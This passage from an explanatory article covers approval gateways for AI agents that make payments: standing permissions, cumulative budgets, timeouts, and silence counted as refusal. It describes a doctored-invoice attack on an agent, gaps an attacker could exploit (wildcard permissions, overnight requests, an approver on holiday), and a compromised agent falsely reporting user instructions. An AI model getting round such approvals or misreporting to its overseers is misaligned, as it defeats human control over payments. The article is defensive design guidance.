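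With a standing permission, the user approves future actions in advance instead of judging each one as it arises. AWS recommends tying each permission to a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, recording it, and letting the user revoke it. Risky actions should either be ineligible for standing permission or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS warns against wildcard permissions, which cover every future action of a type, because they remove human oversight of all those actions.

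Someone who pays the same supplier every month might sensibly allow the agent to pay up to 500 euros per month to one account number until the end of the year. The doctored invoice would then trigger an approval request, because it names another account. With a permission to "pay invoices under 500 euros", the agent could send the thief 480 euros without an approval request.

A spending limit has to apply to the total as well as to each payment. Kodathala and colleagues found that an AP2 budget is cumulative only if the developer stores earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, a 500-euro budget allows two payments of 480 euros, or 960 in all.

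AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from reusing an advance permission for another purchase unless the merchant has rejected the previous one. This rule applies to the agent, and a compromised agent won't follow it, so the companies that receive the mandates need their own record of which ones an agent has already used.

### When nobody answers

If the user is asleep, on a plane or without a phone signal, a gateway can keep waiting, send the request to someone else or time out. The time limits in published examples vary widely. In Fernandez and colleagues' example, a CIBA request expires after 120 seconds. Microsoft's sample policy for deletions requires two approvals within 30 minutes. Cloudflare's expense example sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after seven days.

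Long waits for approval suit expense claims better than stock trades, where the price may have changed by the time the user agrees. But AWS warns that a request with no time limit can leave an agent stalled indefinitely.

Whatever the time limit, silence has to count as refusal. If it counted as consent, an attacker could get a request approved without deceiving the user or stealing a code, either by getting the agent to send it while the user is asleep or by blocking the notification. A request could also be approved just because the user had left their phone at home.

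The payment should also stay on hold if the notification service breaks down or the gateway can't read its rules. Engineers call this failing closed. A genuine invoice may go unpaid and incur a late fee, but the user can still pay it, whereas a completed transfer to a thief may be impossible to recover.

A gateway should still record unanswered requests separately from explicit refusals. Model Context Protocol has one response for a user who declines and another for a user who closes the window or whose page fails to load. Neither permits the action, but after the second it makes sense to ask again later. If a gateway locks an agent out after three denials and counts unanswered requests as denials, three requests sent overnight could lock the agent out while the user is asleep.

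AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager and, if they don't answer either, normally blocking the action. But the substitute may know less about a supplier than the usual approver, and an attacker who knows when the approver is on holiday could send an invoice then. The operator should choose the substitute in advance so that the agent can't pick whoever is most likely to agree.

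### Agents that run unattended

Some agents run on a schedule with no user present. Their requests arrive unexpectedly, which may make the user more suspicious but also less able to judge them.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can require approval for any action that the agent started without an instruction from the user. However, the agent itself reports whether there was an instruction, and a compromised agent could report this falsely. The approval card labels this information as unverified. A gateway that receives the user's instructions directly could check the agent's report, but one that receives only tool calls should base its decision on the action's type, recipient and amount.

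Limits that the user signs in advance suit unattended work better, if they expire soon. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. If an action falls outside the limits, the agent can prepare it overnight and leave the last step to the user. A payment to an unfamiliar account, such as the one on the doctored invoice, would then wait in the gateway until morning.
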